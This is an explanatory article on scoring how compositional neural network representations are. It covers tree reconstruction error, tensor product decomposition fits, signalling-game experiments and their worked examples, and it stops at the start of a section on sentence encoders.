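# Measuring how compositional a learned representation is

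## What does it mean to score a representation for compositionality?

Compositionality is a property of systems that represent things, and natural languages are the standard example. In a compositional language, the meaning of a complex expression depends only on its structure and the meanings of its parts. Someone who knows the words "striped" and "teapot" and how English joins an adjective to a noun can understand "striped teapot" without having seen or heard the phrase before. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality*, most contemporary work in semantics presupposes this principle. The idea also applies to systems other than languages. A No-Left-Turn sign, for example, has a shape, a colour pattern and an arrow, and each appears in other signs with much the same meaning.

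During training, a neural network learns to represent each input as a vector (a list of numbers) or, if its task is to send messages, as a string of symbols. No engineer writes the rules of these codes, so we don't know in advance whether a given network's code has parts that combine in a regular way. Over the past two decades, researchers have proposed several numerical scores to measure this. The scores rest on different assumptions about how parts combine, and they can rank the same codes in different orders. Researchers also dispute how well the scores predict a network's success on unfamiliar inputs.

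### Parts, trees and rules

Suppose a network has to encode four pictures: a red circle, a red triangle, a blue circle and a blue triangle. The vector or string it produces for a picture x is the representation of x, written f(x). The terms "primitive" and "derivation" come from *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning* (Andreas, 2019). Primitives are the smallest parts of an input's description, here red, blue, circle and triangle. A derivation is the tree that records which primitives make up an input and how they group together. The derivation of the red circle is the pair ⟨red, circle⟩. The table gives two codes that such a network might learn.

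| Picture | Derivation | Vector code | String code |
|---|---|---|---|
| red circle | ⟨red, circle⟩ | (1, 1) | kkoo |
| red triangle | ⟨red, triangle⟩ | (1, 5) | kkbb |
| blue circle | ⟨blue, circle⟩ | (5, 1) | xxoo |
| blue triangle | ⟨blue, triangle⟩ | (5, 5) | xxbb |

The composition function is the rule that combines the representations of parts into the representation of the whole. In the vector code, the rule is addition. If red is (1, 0), blue is (5, 0), circle is (0, 1) and triangle is (0, 5), each picture's vector is the sum of its colour and shape vectors. In the string code, the rule is concatenation, which means writing one piece after the other. The pieces are "kk" for red, "xx" for blue, "oo" for circle and "bb" for triangle.

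The grouping in the tree matters when a picture holds two objects. A green square beside a blue triangle has the same four primitives as a green triangle beside a blue square, and only the derivations differ. The first is ⟨⟨green, square⟩, ⟨blue, triangle⟩⟩ and the second is ⟨⟨green, triangle⟩, ⟨blue, square⟩⟩. Plain addition gives both pictures the same code, as Andreas points out, so a researcher who expects a network to keep them apart has to assume a different composition function.

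The exact definition of compositionality goes back to the logician Richard Montague, who formulated it for language in 1970. Andreas states it for representations of any kind. Let D(x) be the derivation of x, and let ∗ stand for the composition function. The model f is compositional if

f(x) = f(x_a) ∗ f(x_b) whenever D(x) = ⟨D(x_a), D(x_b)⟩.

There are two ways to compute a code for an input, and both must give the same result. One encodes the whole input directly. The other splits the input into its parts, encodes each part, and combines the codes with ∗. For the blue triangle, the first gives (5, 5), and the second gives (5, 0) + (0, 5), which is also (5, 5). Mathematicians call a mapping that preserves structure in this way a homomorphism. The same ∗ must work for every input, and it can use only the codes of the parts.

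This condition constrains a representation only if the choice of ∗ is limited. Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024) observe in *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* that the usual definition allows any function, including one that lists an arbitrary result for each combination, much as a dictionary has to list the meaning of "kick the bucket". Redefining the meanings can also make the condition trivial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 1994 result in which Zadrozny showed that any assignment of meanings to strings can be made compositional by replacing the old meanings with new ones from which the old can be recovered. A useful score therefore has to restrict or penalize the choice of ∗, and much of the disagreement between measures comes from how they do so.

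### From a yes-or-no condition to a degree

A linguist can apply Montague's condition to a fragment of English because the words are written down and a grammar specifies how to group them. Andreas identifies two obstacles to applying it to a trained network.

One problem is that the codes for the parts are missing. The network produces codes for whole pictures and may never have received "blue" without a shape. In that case there is no f(blue) to look up, and the researcher has to infer one from the codes of blue things. More than one answer may fit. In the vector code above, (2, 2) for red, (6, 2) for blue, (−1, −1) for circle and (−1, 3) for triangle add up to the same four codes as the part vectors given earlier.

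The other obstacle is that learned codes are irregular. If the string for the red triangle in the table were "kkbo" instead of "kkbb", no assignment of strings to the four primitives would yield all four messages by concatenation. The condition would fail just as it does for four random strings, even though three of the messages and most of the fourth still follow the rule. Human languages are irregular too. Elmoznino and colleagues note that the meanings of words depend to some degree on the words around them, yet people consider language largely compositional. *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2020) raises both obstacles for codes that networks invent. Linguists' definitions assume full knowledge of the primitive expressions and the rules for combining them, and they classify a language only as compositional or not, whereas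 comparing codes requires a measure of degree.

Andreas proposes a graded score. The researcher fixes the form of the rule for combining parts, searches for the part codes that come closest to reproducing the network's representations, and uses the remaining mismatch as the measure. Representations that follow the rule with a few exceptions or a little noise therefore score better than arbitrary ones.

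### The signalling game

Many experiments on these measures have two networks invent a code while playing a game derived from one that the philosopher David Lewis devised. According to *Emergent Language* (Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues, 2024), a speaker in Lewis's game describes an object and a listener has to identify it among several options. The networks' code is an emergent language, meaning that they develop it by interacting rather than having it programmed in advance.

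Chaabouni and colleagues have the listener reconstruct the object instead of picking it out, because earlier work had found that the number and distribution of the wrong options affect the language. One network, Sender, receives an object as a list of attributes and values, such as colour red and shape circle, and emits a message with a fixed number of symbols from a fixed vocabulary. A second network, Receiver, gets only the message and has to output the value of every attribute. The pair succeeds if Receiver's output matches Sender's input.

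The symbols have no meaning at the start. Training adjusts both networks to make correct reconstruction more likely, and any message that lets Receiver reconstruct the object will do. A Sender could score perfectly in training by giving each training object its own arbitrary message, as long as Receiver had learned which object each message stood for. There are usually more than enough possible messages for this. In one of the settings that Chaabouni and colleagues examine closely, two attributes with 100 values each make 10,000 possible objects, while three symbols from a vocabulary of 100 make a million possible messages. The game is convenient for measurement because the experimenter knows the derivation of every input and can collect the message for each one.

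### Familiar parts in new combinations

Much of the interest in compositional codes comes from the hope that they will help with compositional generalization, which is correct behaviour on combinations of familiar parts that were absent from training. In an example from Elmoznino and colleagues, a vision model trained on cows and beaches only separately still produces a meaningful representation of a cow on a beach.

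Researchers test for it by holding some combinations out of training. In an example from Chaabouni and colleagues, the networks train on blue triangles and red circles, and blue circles appear only in the test. Sender must compose a message for an object it has never encountered, and Receiver must interpret that message. Both "blue" and "circle" have to occur in training, since otherwise the test would measure whether the networks know a part, not whether they can combine parts. Chaabouni and colleagues trained on 90% of the possible objects and tested on the other 10%. They evaluated only Sender-Receiver pairs with more than 99.9% accuracy on the training objects, so that they would not mistake a failure to learn the game for a failure to extend the code.

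Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, test image classifiers using a grid of n colours by n shapes. Each colour and each shape appears in k training combinations. With n = 4 and k = 2, the classifier trains on 8 of the 16 combinations and is tested on the other 8.

A model can do well on a single split by luck. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) therefore uses a much stricter definition. A readout, which is a simple classifier that takes the representation as its input, must be right on the entire grid for every admissible choice of training cells. Its predicted probabilities must also be the same for every choice. The paper treats this last requirement as an idealization that real models may meet only approximately.

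Held-out tests also differ in the kind of generalisation they require. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, revisit a distinction that Hadley drew in 1994. A system has weak systematicity if it can process new combinations of words when each word is in a position it occupied in training, and strong systematicity if it can process words in positions that are new for them. By analogy, the blue-circle test is a test of weak systematicity, because blue has already appeared as a colour and circle as a shape. Kim and Linzen (2020) set the harder task. Networks that had seen "hedgehog" only as the subject of a sentence often made errors when it appeared as the object, as McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*.

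### Decodability, structure and behaviour

Three questions about a code are easy to confuse: whether a classifier can recover the parts from it (decodability), whether a simple rule builds it out of codes for the parts (structure), and whether the network behaves correctly on new combinations (behaviour). Answering yes to one does not settle the others.

Researchers usually test decodability with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property of the input from the representation. *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs* (2026) used linear probes to predict entailment labels in two adjective-noun tasks, and the probes performed consistently above chance across language models and layers. This is good evidence that the representations contain the information, but it doesn't show whether the vector for a phrase is any regular combination of the vectors for its adjective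 and noun.

A small change to the vector code in the table shows the gap. Suppose the blue triangle moves from (5, 5) to (2, 4) and the other three pictures stay where they are. Colour is still perfectly decodable, since the first coordinate is 1 for red things and at least 2 for blue things. Shape is too, since the second coordinate is 1 for circles and at least 4 for triangles. But the code is no longer additive, because the other three vectors imply that the blue triangle belongs at (5, 5). If a colour classifier trained without the blue triangle puts its boundary at 3, midway between the red codes at 1 and the blue circle at 5, it will classify the blue triangle, at 2, as red.

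Uselis and colleagues (2025) also point out that a probe may succeed only because its training set covered all the combinations. The held-out test prevents this by leaving some combinations out of training. In networks they trained from scratch, at one stage probes recovered the parts with 100% accuracy while accuracy on unseen combinations was 60 to 80%.

Compositional structure does not guarantee compositional behaviour either. McCoy and colleagues argue this with a thought experiment about word2vec, a 2013 model that stores one vector per word in a lookup table. Its vectors are known for an additive pattern: king minus man plus woman lands close to queen. Later work has questioned the pattern, and McCoy and colleagues assume it only for the sake of argument. If the training text had never contained "queen", training would not have moved its vector to the right place, because nothing in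 a lookup table forces related words to have related vectors. The remaining vectors could be as compositional as before, and the model would still fail on the missing combination. McCoy and colleagues leave it to future work to determine whether anything like this happens in more complex networks.

Correct behaviour is weak evidence of structure unless the task leaves no other way to succeed. Vegner and colleagues draw a warning from psychology experiments that tested whether animals can reason about "same" and "different". The animals saw a pair of items and had to choose another pair that stood in the same relation. Some succeeded by responding to the amount of variety in each set, without reasoning about relations. Chaabouni and colleagues found more direct evidence in emergent languages, some of which generalized perfectly without fitting intuitive notions of compositionality. Failure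 is also ambiguous, because one component of a network may have well-structured codes that a later component cannot use.

### The families of measures

The main measures all assess structure, but they use different evidence for it. Tree reconstruction error is the average distance between a network's representations and the best approximations that can be built from the derivations with a chosen composition function. *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings* (2025) groups it with older tests of word vectors that also check whether a representation is close to a sum of its parts. Tensor product decomposition fits a more specific rule, which ties each element to its position and then adds the results. Topographic similarity uses only distances and is high when similar inputs have similar codes. Disentanglement scores are high when each position in a message,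 or each symbol wherever it occurs, carries information about a single attribute. Under compression-based measures, a code is compositional to the extent that it is rich but can be described briefly as a simple function of discrete parts.

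## How does tree reconstruction error work?

Andreas computes tree reconstruction error (TRE) by fitting a second, explicitly compositional model to the network's output. The error is the part of the output that this second model cannot reproduce.

### The procedure

The researcher first chooses a distance function δ and a composition function ∗. The distance function measures the mismatch between two representations as a non-negative number that is zero only when they are identical. The researcher then gives each primitive its own vector, written η with the primitive's name as a subscript, such as η_red or η_blue. These vectors can start with any values.

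The part vectors and ∗ together define the second model, f̂. Its input is a derivation instead of a picture:

f̂(d) = η_d if d is a primitive

f̂(⟨d, d′⟩) = f̂(d) ∗ f̂(d′) for every other derivation

In a tree with several levels, ∗ combines the lowest branches first and then works upwards. The search adjusts the part vectors until they minimize the total distance over all n inputs in the dataset:

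Σ_i δ(f(x_i), f̂(D(x_i)))

With the best part vectors in place, the error on one input x and the average over the dataset X are

TRE(x) = δ(f(x), f̂(D(x)))

TRE(X) = (1/n) Σ_i TRE(x_i)

For vectors, Andreas searches by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes all the parameters a little to lower the total. If the search stops before it reaches the minimum, the code will seem less compositional than it is.

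Andreas links TRE to Montague's definition by proving in Remark 1 that TRE(x) is zero for every input exactly when f(x) = f(x_a) ∗ f(x_b) for every input. If this condition holds, the network's own codes for the parts can be used as the η vectors, which makes f̂ equal to f and every error zero. Conversely, if every error is zero, f equals f̂ on every input, so f meets the condition because f̂ does by construction. When a network has never encoded "blue" without a shape, the fitted η_blue replaces the missing f(blue).

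The fitted part vectors themselves mean less than the error does, because under addition many different sets of them give the same sums.

### A worked example

Let the distance be squared Euclidean distance, the sum of the squared differences between coordinates, and let ∗ be addition. The table shows a perfectly additive code and a second code that differs from it only in the vector for the blue square.

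| Picture | Additive code | Altered code | Best sum for the altered code | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red circle | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 0.9) | (0, 0.1) |
| red square | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0.1) | (0, −0.1) |
| blue circle | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1.1) | (0, −0.1) |
| blue square | (0, 0) | (0, 0.4) | (0, 0.3) | (0, 0.1) |

For the additive code, the part vectors (1, 0) for red, (0, 1) for circle and (0, 0) for both blue and square add up to the codes of all four pictures, so TRE is 0.

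In the altered code, going from square to circle raises the second coordinate by 1 for red things and by only 0.6 for blue things. The difference, 0.4, is the interaction contrast. No choice of part vectors can produce it, because in any additive code the step from square to circle is the same for every colour. The remainders must therefore make up the whole 0.4. Because they are squared, one large remainder adds more error than several small ones, so the best fit splits the 0.4 evenly and leaves +0.1 or −0.1 in each of the four cells. Each picture then has an error of 0.1² = 0.01, so the average over the dataset is also 0.01. Keeping the original part vectors would have left an error of 0.4² = 0.16 on the blue square alone, an average of 0.04.

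The remainder for each picture, called its interaction, is what is left of the representation after subtracting the best sum of part vectors. Only the blue square moved, but all four pictures have the same error, so TRE(x) cannot identify the exception on a grid this small. It could on a grid of ten colours by ten shapes, where the same move would leave a remainder of 0.324 at the picture that moved and at most 0.036 at any other.

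These results depend on the choice of distance. Under L1 distance, the sum of absolute differences, the total error is 0.4 whether the remainder is spread across the four pictures or falls entirely on the blue square. TRE for the dataset is then 0.1, but the errors of the individual pictures depend on which of the equally good solutions the search finds.

The dataset also has to contain enough combinations. If the blue square were missing, addition could fit the other three vectors exactly, whatever they were, so a TRE of 0 would not be evidence that the representation is compositional.

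### Messages made of symbols

Strings such as "kkoo" can't be added numerically, so Andreas turns each symbol into a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 in the place reserved for that symbol and 0 everywhere else. A message is a stack of these vectors, one for each position. The distance between messages is L1, so two messages that differ in one position are 2 apart. The part codes may contain fractions, such as 0.7 of a "k" and 0.3 of an "x" in the same position, which allows gradient descent to change them gradually.

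Addition can describe the string code for single objects from the previous section. The vector for red has "kk" in the first two positions and zeros in the last two, the vector for circle has zeros followed by "oo", and their sum is "kkoo". Addition fails when the same part can occur in more than one place. Suppose the inputs are ordered pairs of colours, and the network writes "gb" for green followed by blue and "bg" for blue followed by green. Since η_green + η_blue equals η_blue + η_green, both messages get the same approximation. The two messages are 4 apart, so their average error cannot fall below 2, even though the code is regular.

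To handle order, Andreas replaces addition with

θ ∗ θ′ = Aθ + Bθ′

Here θ is the code for the left branch of the tree, θ′ is the code for the right branch, and A and B are matrices that the search fits along with the part vectors. In the two-colour example, let η_green be a "g" in the first position and η_blue a "b" in the first position. If A leaves a code unchanged and B moves the symbol in the first position to the second, then Aη_green + Bη_blue is "gb" and Aη_blue + Bη_green is "bg", so the error is zero.

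Andreas uses this rule for a game in which each input is a pair of objects with two attributes each, and each message has four symbols from a vocabulary of 16. The rule applies at both levels of the tree, so the approximation for ⟨⟨green, square⟩, ⟨blue, triangle⟩⟩ is

AAη_green + ABη_square + BAη_blue + BBη_triangle

If green and blue swap positions, the green vector passes through BA instead of AA and can end up in a different part of the message. The matrices can move symbols between positions, but they can't turn one symbol into another. The composition function needs some restriction like this, because an unrestricted one can reproduce any code in which each input has its own derivation.

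Korbak, Zubek and Rączaszek-Leonardi (2020), in *Measuring non-trivial compositionality in emergent communication*, apply the same formula to messages about 25 colours and 25 shapes. Their matrices act on all the symbols and positions at once, so they can exchange symbols as well as move them. They also replace L1 with cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the model assigns less probability to the correct symbol. In one of their test codes, each symbol stands for both a colour and a shape, so "d" means blue in the first position and square in the second. Plain addition and the matrix rule performed similarly on the codes they tested. This is expected because a colour never takes the place of a shape in their inputs, so the part vectors can encode position by themselves. A game with two objects would have shown a difference between the two rules.

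### Compression during training

In one experiment, Andreas compares TRE with the mutual information between a network's inputs and its representations as the network learns. Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another. According to the information bottleneck theory, which Tishby and Zaslavsky proposed in 2015, a network first learns to reduce its errors and then compresses its representations, discarding details of the input that its task does not require. A fall in mutual information indicates this compression. Andreas investigated whether a network finds a compositional code during this later phase.

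The task used Color MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in various colours. The network received two pictures that shared a concept, such as "digit 8 on a black background" or "green with heavy stroke", and had to decide whether a third picture showed the same concept. It computed a vector θ from the first two pictures and used it to classify the third. Andreas measured the TRE of these vectors. Each derivation was a single attribute or a pair of attributes, drawn from background colour, digit colour, digit identity and stroke type. The composition function was addition, and the distance was cosine distance, 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors.

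Andreas trained the network ten times on 9,000 sets of three pictures and computed TRE and the estimated mutual information on 500 other examples. Accuracy on those examples averaged 75.2%. It could not reach 100% because two pictures don't fully determine which concept they illustrate. TRE and the estimated mutual information both started low and rose, then fell together after the mutual information peaked. Their correlation across the ten runs was r = 0.70, or 0.71 counting only the part of each run after the peak.

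The result fits the hypothesis, but the estimate of mutual information is open to dispute. In a deterministic network, the estimate depends on assumptions such as how one bins the activations. *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (Saxe et al., 2019) showed that with simple binning, the choice of activation function largely determines whether a compression phase appears. Tanh flattens out near −1 and 1, and the estimate falls as a network's units approach those limits. The vector θ in Andreas's network is the output of a tanh layer, so this saturation may have caused some of the fall in estimated mutual information.

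Later work still found compression in some networks. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, computed mutual information exactly instead of estimating it, by studying networks whose numbers take only a limited set of values. The output layer compressed in all their experiments, but compression in the hidden layers depended on the activation function. According to *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), Gabrié and colleagues found in 2019 that compression can occur even with ReLU, an activation function with no upper limit, if the input mixes relevant and irrelevant information. The digit task's input mixes them, since a concept involves at most two of the four attributes. Real compression is therefore plausible in Andreas's network, but we can't distinguish it from saturation using the correlation of 0.70.

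### Noun compounds and human judgement

A second experiment compares TRE with a more direct standard, human judgments. English compounds range from those whose meaning follows from their words, such as "graduate student", to those whose meaning mostly doesn't, such as "gravy train". If TRE works as intended, the vector for "gravy train" should be harder to build from parts than the vector for "graduate student".

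Andreas trained 100-dimensional word vectors on 250 million words from the New York Times section of a news corpus, using a method that gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts. Before training, Andreas joined each compound into a single word, so its vector came from the contexts of the whole compound and did not have to resemble the sum of its words' vectors. The composition function was again addition, and the distance was cosine distance. The human ratings came from a 2011 dataset by Reddy and colleagues, in which people scored noun-noun compounds from 0 to 5 for compositionality.

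The rank correlation between TRE and the ratings was −0.34 (p < 0.01). A negative correlation was expected, because a high TRE means a poor fit and a high rating means a transparent compound. "Application form", "polo shirt" and "research project" had the lowest errors, and "fine line", "lip service" and "nest egg" had the highest. Andreas presents the experiment as a reproduction of earlier work by Salehi and colleagues, who used existing vectors for the single words instead of searching for them.

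These examples are convincing, but a correlation of −0.34 is modest and leaves nearly nine-tenths of the variation in the ranks unexplained. The composition function may be partly responsible. Addition predicts the same vector for "house boat" and "boat house", even though the first is a vessel and the second is a building. A compound can have a high error because its meaning is idiomatic or because English combines its two nouns in a way that addition can't express, and TRE does not distinguish between these causes. Andreas suggests that future work could use learned composition functions.

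### What a low or high error can conceal

The researcher supplies the derivations, and describing the same inputs differently can reverse the conclusion about whether a code is compositional. Take a code that gives 1 to red circles and blue squares and 0 to red squares and blue circles. With colour and shape as the primitives, the interaction contrast is 2 and every picture has a squared error of 0.25. But if the pictures are cards in a game where red circles and blue squares belong to one team and the other two cards to the opposing team, then using team as a primitive gives an error of zero. A high TRE shows that a code does not follow the researcher's analysis under the chosen rule, but the code may still follow a different one. Andreas notes that without known derivations, the search would have to discover the grammar and the part vectors at the same time.

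Raw values also depend on the scale of the vectors. Multiplying every vector by 10 multiplies the squared error by 100 without changing the structure. The distance function can also change which of two models has the lower error. Wu and Goodman (2019), in *Multimodal Generative Models for Compositional Representation Learning*, measured TRE for several models' representations of pictures of coloured geometric shapes. They compared two types of model trained on images alone, a variational autoencoder (VAE) and a generative adversarial network (GAN), using a linear rule to combine the attributes of each object. The VAE had the lower error under Euclidean distance (4.47 against 4.61), but the GAN had the lower error under L1 distance (19.51 against 21.49). When they used a three-layer network to combine the attributes, the VAE's Euclidean error dropped to 2.61, although its representations had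 not changed.

Their main finding was more stable. Two models trained on images with captions had lower errors than both image-only models under every distance and composition function they tried. But these errors are raw distances, which tend to be smaller for models with shorter vectors, so correcting for vector length would make the comparison stronger.

Cosine distance depends only on the direction of a vector, so it removes the problem of overall scale but misses any irregularity in length. In the vector code from the previous section, the blue triangle was at (5, 5), the sum of its parts. Moving it to (2, 2) breaks the additive pattern, and the squared Euclidean error rises from 0 to 1.125 per picture. Under cosine distance the error is still 0, because (2, 2) and (5, 5) point in the same direction. Cosine distance therefore doesn't meet Andreas's requirement that only identical representations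 have a distance of zero. A perfect score in the digit and compound experiments would have shown that Montague's condition held for the directions of the vectors, but not necessarily for their lengths.

A more serious problem is that a code can convey nothing and still get a perfect score. Suppose a network gives every picture the vector (3, 3). Setting both colour vectors to (3, 3) and both shape vectors to (0, 0) reproduces the vectors for all four pictures, so TRE is 0. This is not a search error. Montague's condition allows different inputs to have the same code, so by Remark 1 a constant code must score perfectly. Andreas found this problem in the communication game, where many of the languages with low TRE came from trivial strategies such as sending the same message every time. The digit network is a milder case. Its TRE was low early in training because its vectors barely distinguished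 the inputs. A low TRE therefore means little unless the researcher also checks that the code carries the information, for instance by measuring the network's accuracy or using a probe.

### Comparing real attributes with random ones

Sylvain, Petrini and Hjelm (2019), in *Locality and Compositionality in Zero-Shot Learning*, offer a way to make raw values easier to interpret. They studied networks that use a list of attributes, such as wing colour, to recognize classes of image absent from training, such as an unfamiliar species of bird. They wanted to compare networks trained in very different ways, but some kinds of representation are easier to break into parts than others, whatever the parts are. They give VAEs as an example, because training pushes their representations towards a simple bell-shaped distribution.

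Their solution is to compute TRE twice, with addition and cosine distance each time. One calculation uses the images' real attributes, a, and the other uses a table of random zeros and ones, r, in place of the attributes. The score is the TRE ratio:

TRE ratio = TRE(X, a) / TRE(X, r)

A ratio below 1 means that the real attributes reconstruct the representations better than random ones do. Sylvain and colleagues fitted the part vectors only on each dataset's training portion. On a set of bird photographs with 312 attributes, using their smaller type of network, the ratio was 0.76 for an ordinary supervised classifier and 1.06 for a VAE. The best of their basic training methods, which encourages images of the same class to have similar representations, reached 0.64. On a set of animal photographs, the VAE's ratio was 1.40, so the real attributes described its vectors considerably worse than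 random ones did.

The ratio does not depend on the scale of the vectors, since multiplying them all by 10 changes the numerator and the denominator by the same factor. A constant code also cannot earn a perfect score, because both errors are zero and the ratio is undefined, so the researcher can at least see that something is wrong. However, the attributes in the random table are independent, while real attributes tend to occur together (most birds with webbed feet also swim), so the two sets can differ in how flexibly they fit any data. Shuffling the real attribute lists among the images would preserve those patterns and give a closer comparison.

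Neither version detects when a code leaves out part of the input. If a network records colour perfectly and ignores shape, the real attributes reconstruct its code without error and the random ones generally don't, so the ratio is 0, the best possible score.

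## How do tensor product fits test whether elements are bound to positions?

With tree reconstruction error, the researcher chooses the composition function. Tensor product fits always use the same kind of function, which binds each element (the filler) to its position (the role) and adds up the results. In the sequence [5, 2], the fillers are the digits 5 and 2, and the roles are "first" and "second". In "cats chase dogs", the fillers are the three words, and the roles could be subject, verb and object.

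The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky introduced this kind of code in 1987 to let neural networks hold symbolic structures in vectors. The fits test whether ordinary networks learn such codes without being designed to.

### Binding with an outer product

Every filler has a vector f and every role has a vector r. Their outer product, r ⊗ f, is a matrix in which each row is f multiplied by one of the numbers in r. The tensor product representation of a structure is the sum of these matrices over all its filler-role pairs:

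Σ_i r_i ⊗ f_i

Suppose the digit 5 has the vector (1, 2), the digit 2 has (3, 1), "first" has (1, 0) and "second" has (1, 1). The table gives each matrix as its two rows.

| Sequence | Digit in first place | Digit in second place | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| [5, 2] | (1, 2), (0, 0) | (3, 1), (3, 1) | (4, 3), (3, 1) |
| [2, 5] | (3, 1), (0, 0) | (1, 2), (1, 2) | (4, 3), (1, 2) |

The two sequences get different codes because each digit is bound to a different role vector in each sequence. If both positions had the role vector (1, 0), both sums would be (4, 3), (0, 0). With a single shared role, the code depends only on the sum of the filler vectors. Such a code, called a bag of words, records which elements are present and how often, but not their order.

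A simple calculation called unbinding recovers the digit in a given position. In the table, subtracting the second row of a sum from the first gives the vector of the first digit, which is (1, 2) for [5, 2] and (3, 1) for [2, 5]. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, note that exact unbinding is always possible if the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others.

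### Fitting the rule to a trained network

A trained network doesn't come with a list of filler and role vectors. McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018), in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, search for them with a tensor product decomposition network (TPDN). It takes a list of filler-role pairs and computes

M(flatten(Σ_i r_i ⊗ f_i))

Flattening lays the rows of the matrix end to end to make one long vector. A second matrix, M, converts that vector to the size of the network's representation. M also allows for the possibility that the network may hold the same structure in rotated or stretched coordinates. Training adjusts M, the filler vectors and the role vectors to minimize the squared distance between the TPDN's output and the network's vectors.

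The researcher has to decide in advance which roles the elements have, a choice called the role scheme. McCoy and colleagues compared six role schemes, shown here for the sequence [5, 2, 4].

| Role scheme | Role of 5 | Role of 2 | Role of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | first | second | third |
| Right-to-left | third from last | second from last | last |
| Bidirectional | first and third from last | second and second from last | third and last |
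| Neighbours (Wickelroles) | between the start and 2 | between 5 and 4 | between 2 and the end |
| Tree position | left branch | left part of right branch | right part of right branch |
| Bag of words | present | present | present |

Researchers judge a fit in two ways. One is the squared error, divided by the error of a TPDN trained on random vectors. The other is substitution accuracy, which applies to networks with an encoder that turns the input into a vector and a decoder that produces the output from it. Researchers feed the TPDN's vectors to the original decoder in place of the encoder's, without any further training, and count how often the output is correct.

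The two criteria can differ considerably. Zhang and McCoy fitted tensor products to the vectors of recurrent networks, which read a sequence one element at a time. The networks had learned to copy or reverse sequences of six numbers. The fits accounted for an average of 94% of the variation in the vectors, but substitution accuracy was 99.97%, so the decoders evidently did not need the other 6%. Substitution accuracy also detects the constant codes that have a perfect tree reconstruction error, because a decoder that always receives the same vector can't reproduce different sequences.

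### An additive fit over filler-role pairs

Suppose every filler and every role has a one-hot vector. Each outer product then has a single 1, in a cell that belongs to one filler-role pair, and M converts it into whatever vector the corresponding column of M contains. The fitted code for a sequence is a sum of freely chosen vectors, one for each pair:

code[5, 2] ≈ v(5, first) + v(2, second)

This is additive composition with "5 in first place" as a primitive instead of "5". The fit therefore assumes that there are no interactions between pairs. A 5 in first place has to contribute the same vector whatever comes second, so the codes have to satisfy equations such as

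code[5, 2] − code[5, 7] + code[3, 7] = code[3, 2]

Zhang and McCoy tested equations of this kind on their recurrent networks. The code closest to the result of the left-hand side was the correct one in 99.2% of cases.

Lower-dimensional filler and role vectors constrain how the pair vectors can differ. For example, if role vectors were single numbers, a digit's vector in second place would be a multiple of its vector in first place, and that multiple would be the same for every digit. More generally, when there are more roles than role-vector dimensions, at least one role vector is a weighted sum of others. Each filler's vector in that role is then a weighted sum of its vectors in those other roles, with the same weights for every filler.

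In the digit experiments of McCoy and colleagues (2018), filler and role vectors normally had 20 dimensions each. That is enough for ten digits and six left-to-right positions to have linearly independent vectors, so the TPDN could assign any vector to each of the 60 digit-position pairs. A good left-to-right fit therefore shows that the encoding is close to a sum of one vector per pair, but not that the network has one code for 5 and one for "first" that it combines in a regular way. The 21 bidirectional roles leave almost as much freedom.

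McCoy and colleagues also varied the number of filler and role dimensions when fitting a network that reverses sequences. Substitution accuracy rose with each dimension added to the role vectors up to six, the number of right-to-left positions in their data, and then levelled off. Accuracy was 0.67 with 12-dimensional fillers and five-dimensional roles, and 0.99 with 10-dimensional fillers and six-dimensional roles. One would expect this if the decoder has to distinguish six positions. Without M, accuracy never exceeded 0.001.

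### Networks that copy digits

The main test in the 2018 paper used autoencoders, networks that have to reproduce their input, on sequences of one to six digits. The task is good for studying structure because the digits mean nothing, so a network can succeed only by storing which digits occur and where.

McCoy and colleagues (2018) compared three architectures. The unidirectional network reads the sequence and writes the output from left to right. The bidirectional one reads and writes in both directions. The tree-based one follows a tree that the researchers build by grouping digits by their values. The researchers trained five copies of each network from different random starting points on 40,000 sequences and tested them on 5,000 others. They expected each network to use roles that matched its architecture. The table gives the average accuracy of the networks and of the substitutions.

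| Network | Own accuracy | Left-to-right | Right-to-left | Bidirectional | Neighbours | Tree | Bag of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unidirectional | 0.999 | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Bidirectional | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Tree-based | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.96 | 0.01 |

The tree-based network matched the prediction, and only tree roles fitted it. The unidirectional network matched it only roughly, since left-to-right roles worked fairly well but a nearly perfect fit needed bidirectional roles. Bidirectional roles give a digit's position from both the left and the right, and so also the length of the sequence. Their better fit means that the unidirectional network's vector for "5 in second place" must vary a little with length, which left-to-right roles can't express. Only data with sequences of different lengths can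 separate left-to-right, right-to-left and bidirectional roles. If every sequence had six digits, "second" and "fifth from last" would be the same role.

No scheme fitted the bidirectional network. Its own accuracy of 0.83 was lower than that of the other networks, but still far above the best substitution accuracy of 0.18.

McCoy and colleagues then combined every encoder with every decoder, and found that the decoder influenced the roles more than the encoder did. A unidirectional encoder paired with a tree decoder was best described by tree roles (0.88), while a tree encoder paired with a unidirectional decoder was best described by bidirectional ones (0.87). The task also affected the roles. When unidirectional networks were trained to reverse the sequence, the preferred direction switched, with right-to-left roles reaching 0.99 and left-to-right roles only 0.06. The networks kept information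 about order only when the task required it. When they were trained to sort the digits, for which the original order is irrelevant, a bag of words reached 0.89, about as good as any other scheme.

### Sentence encoders

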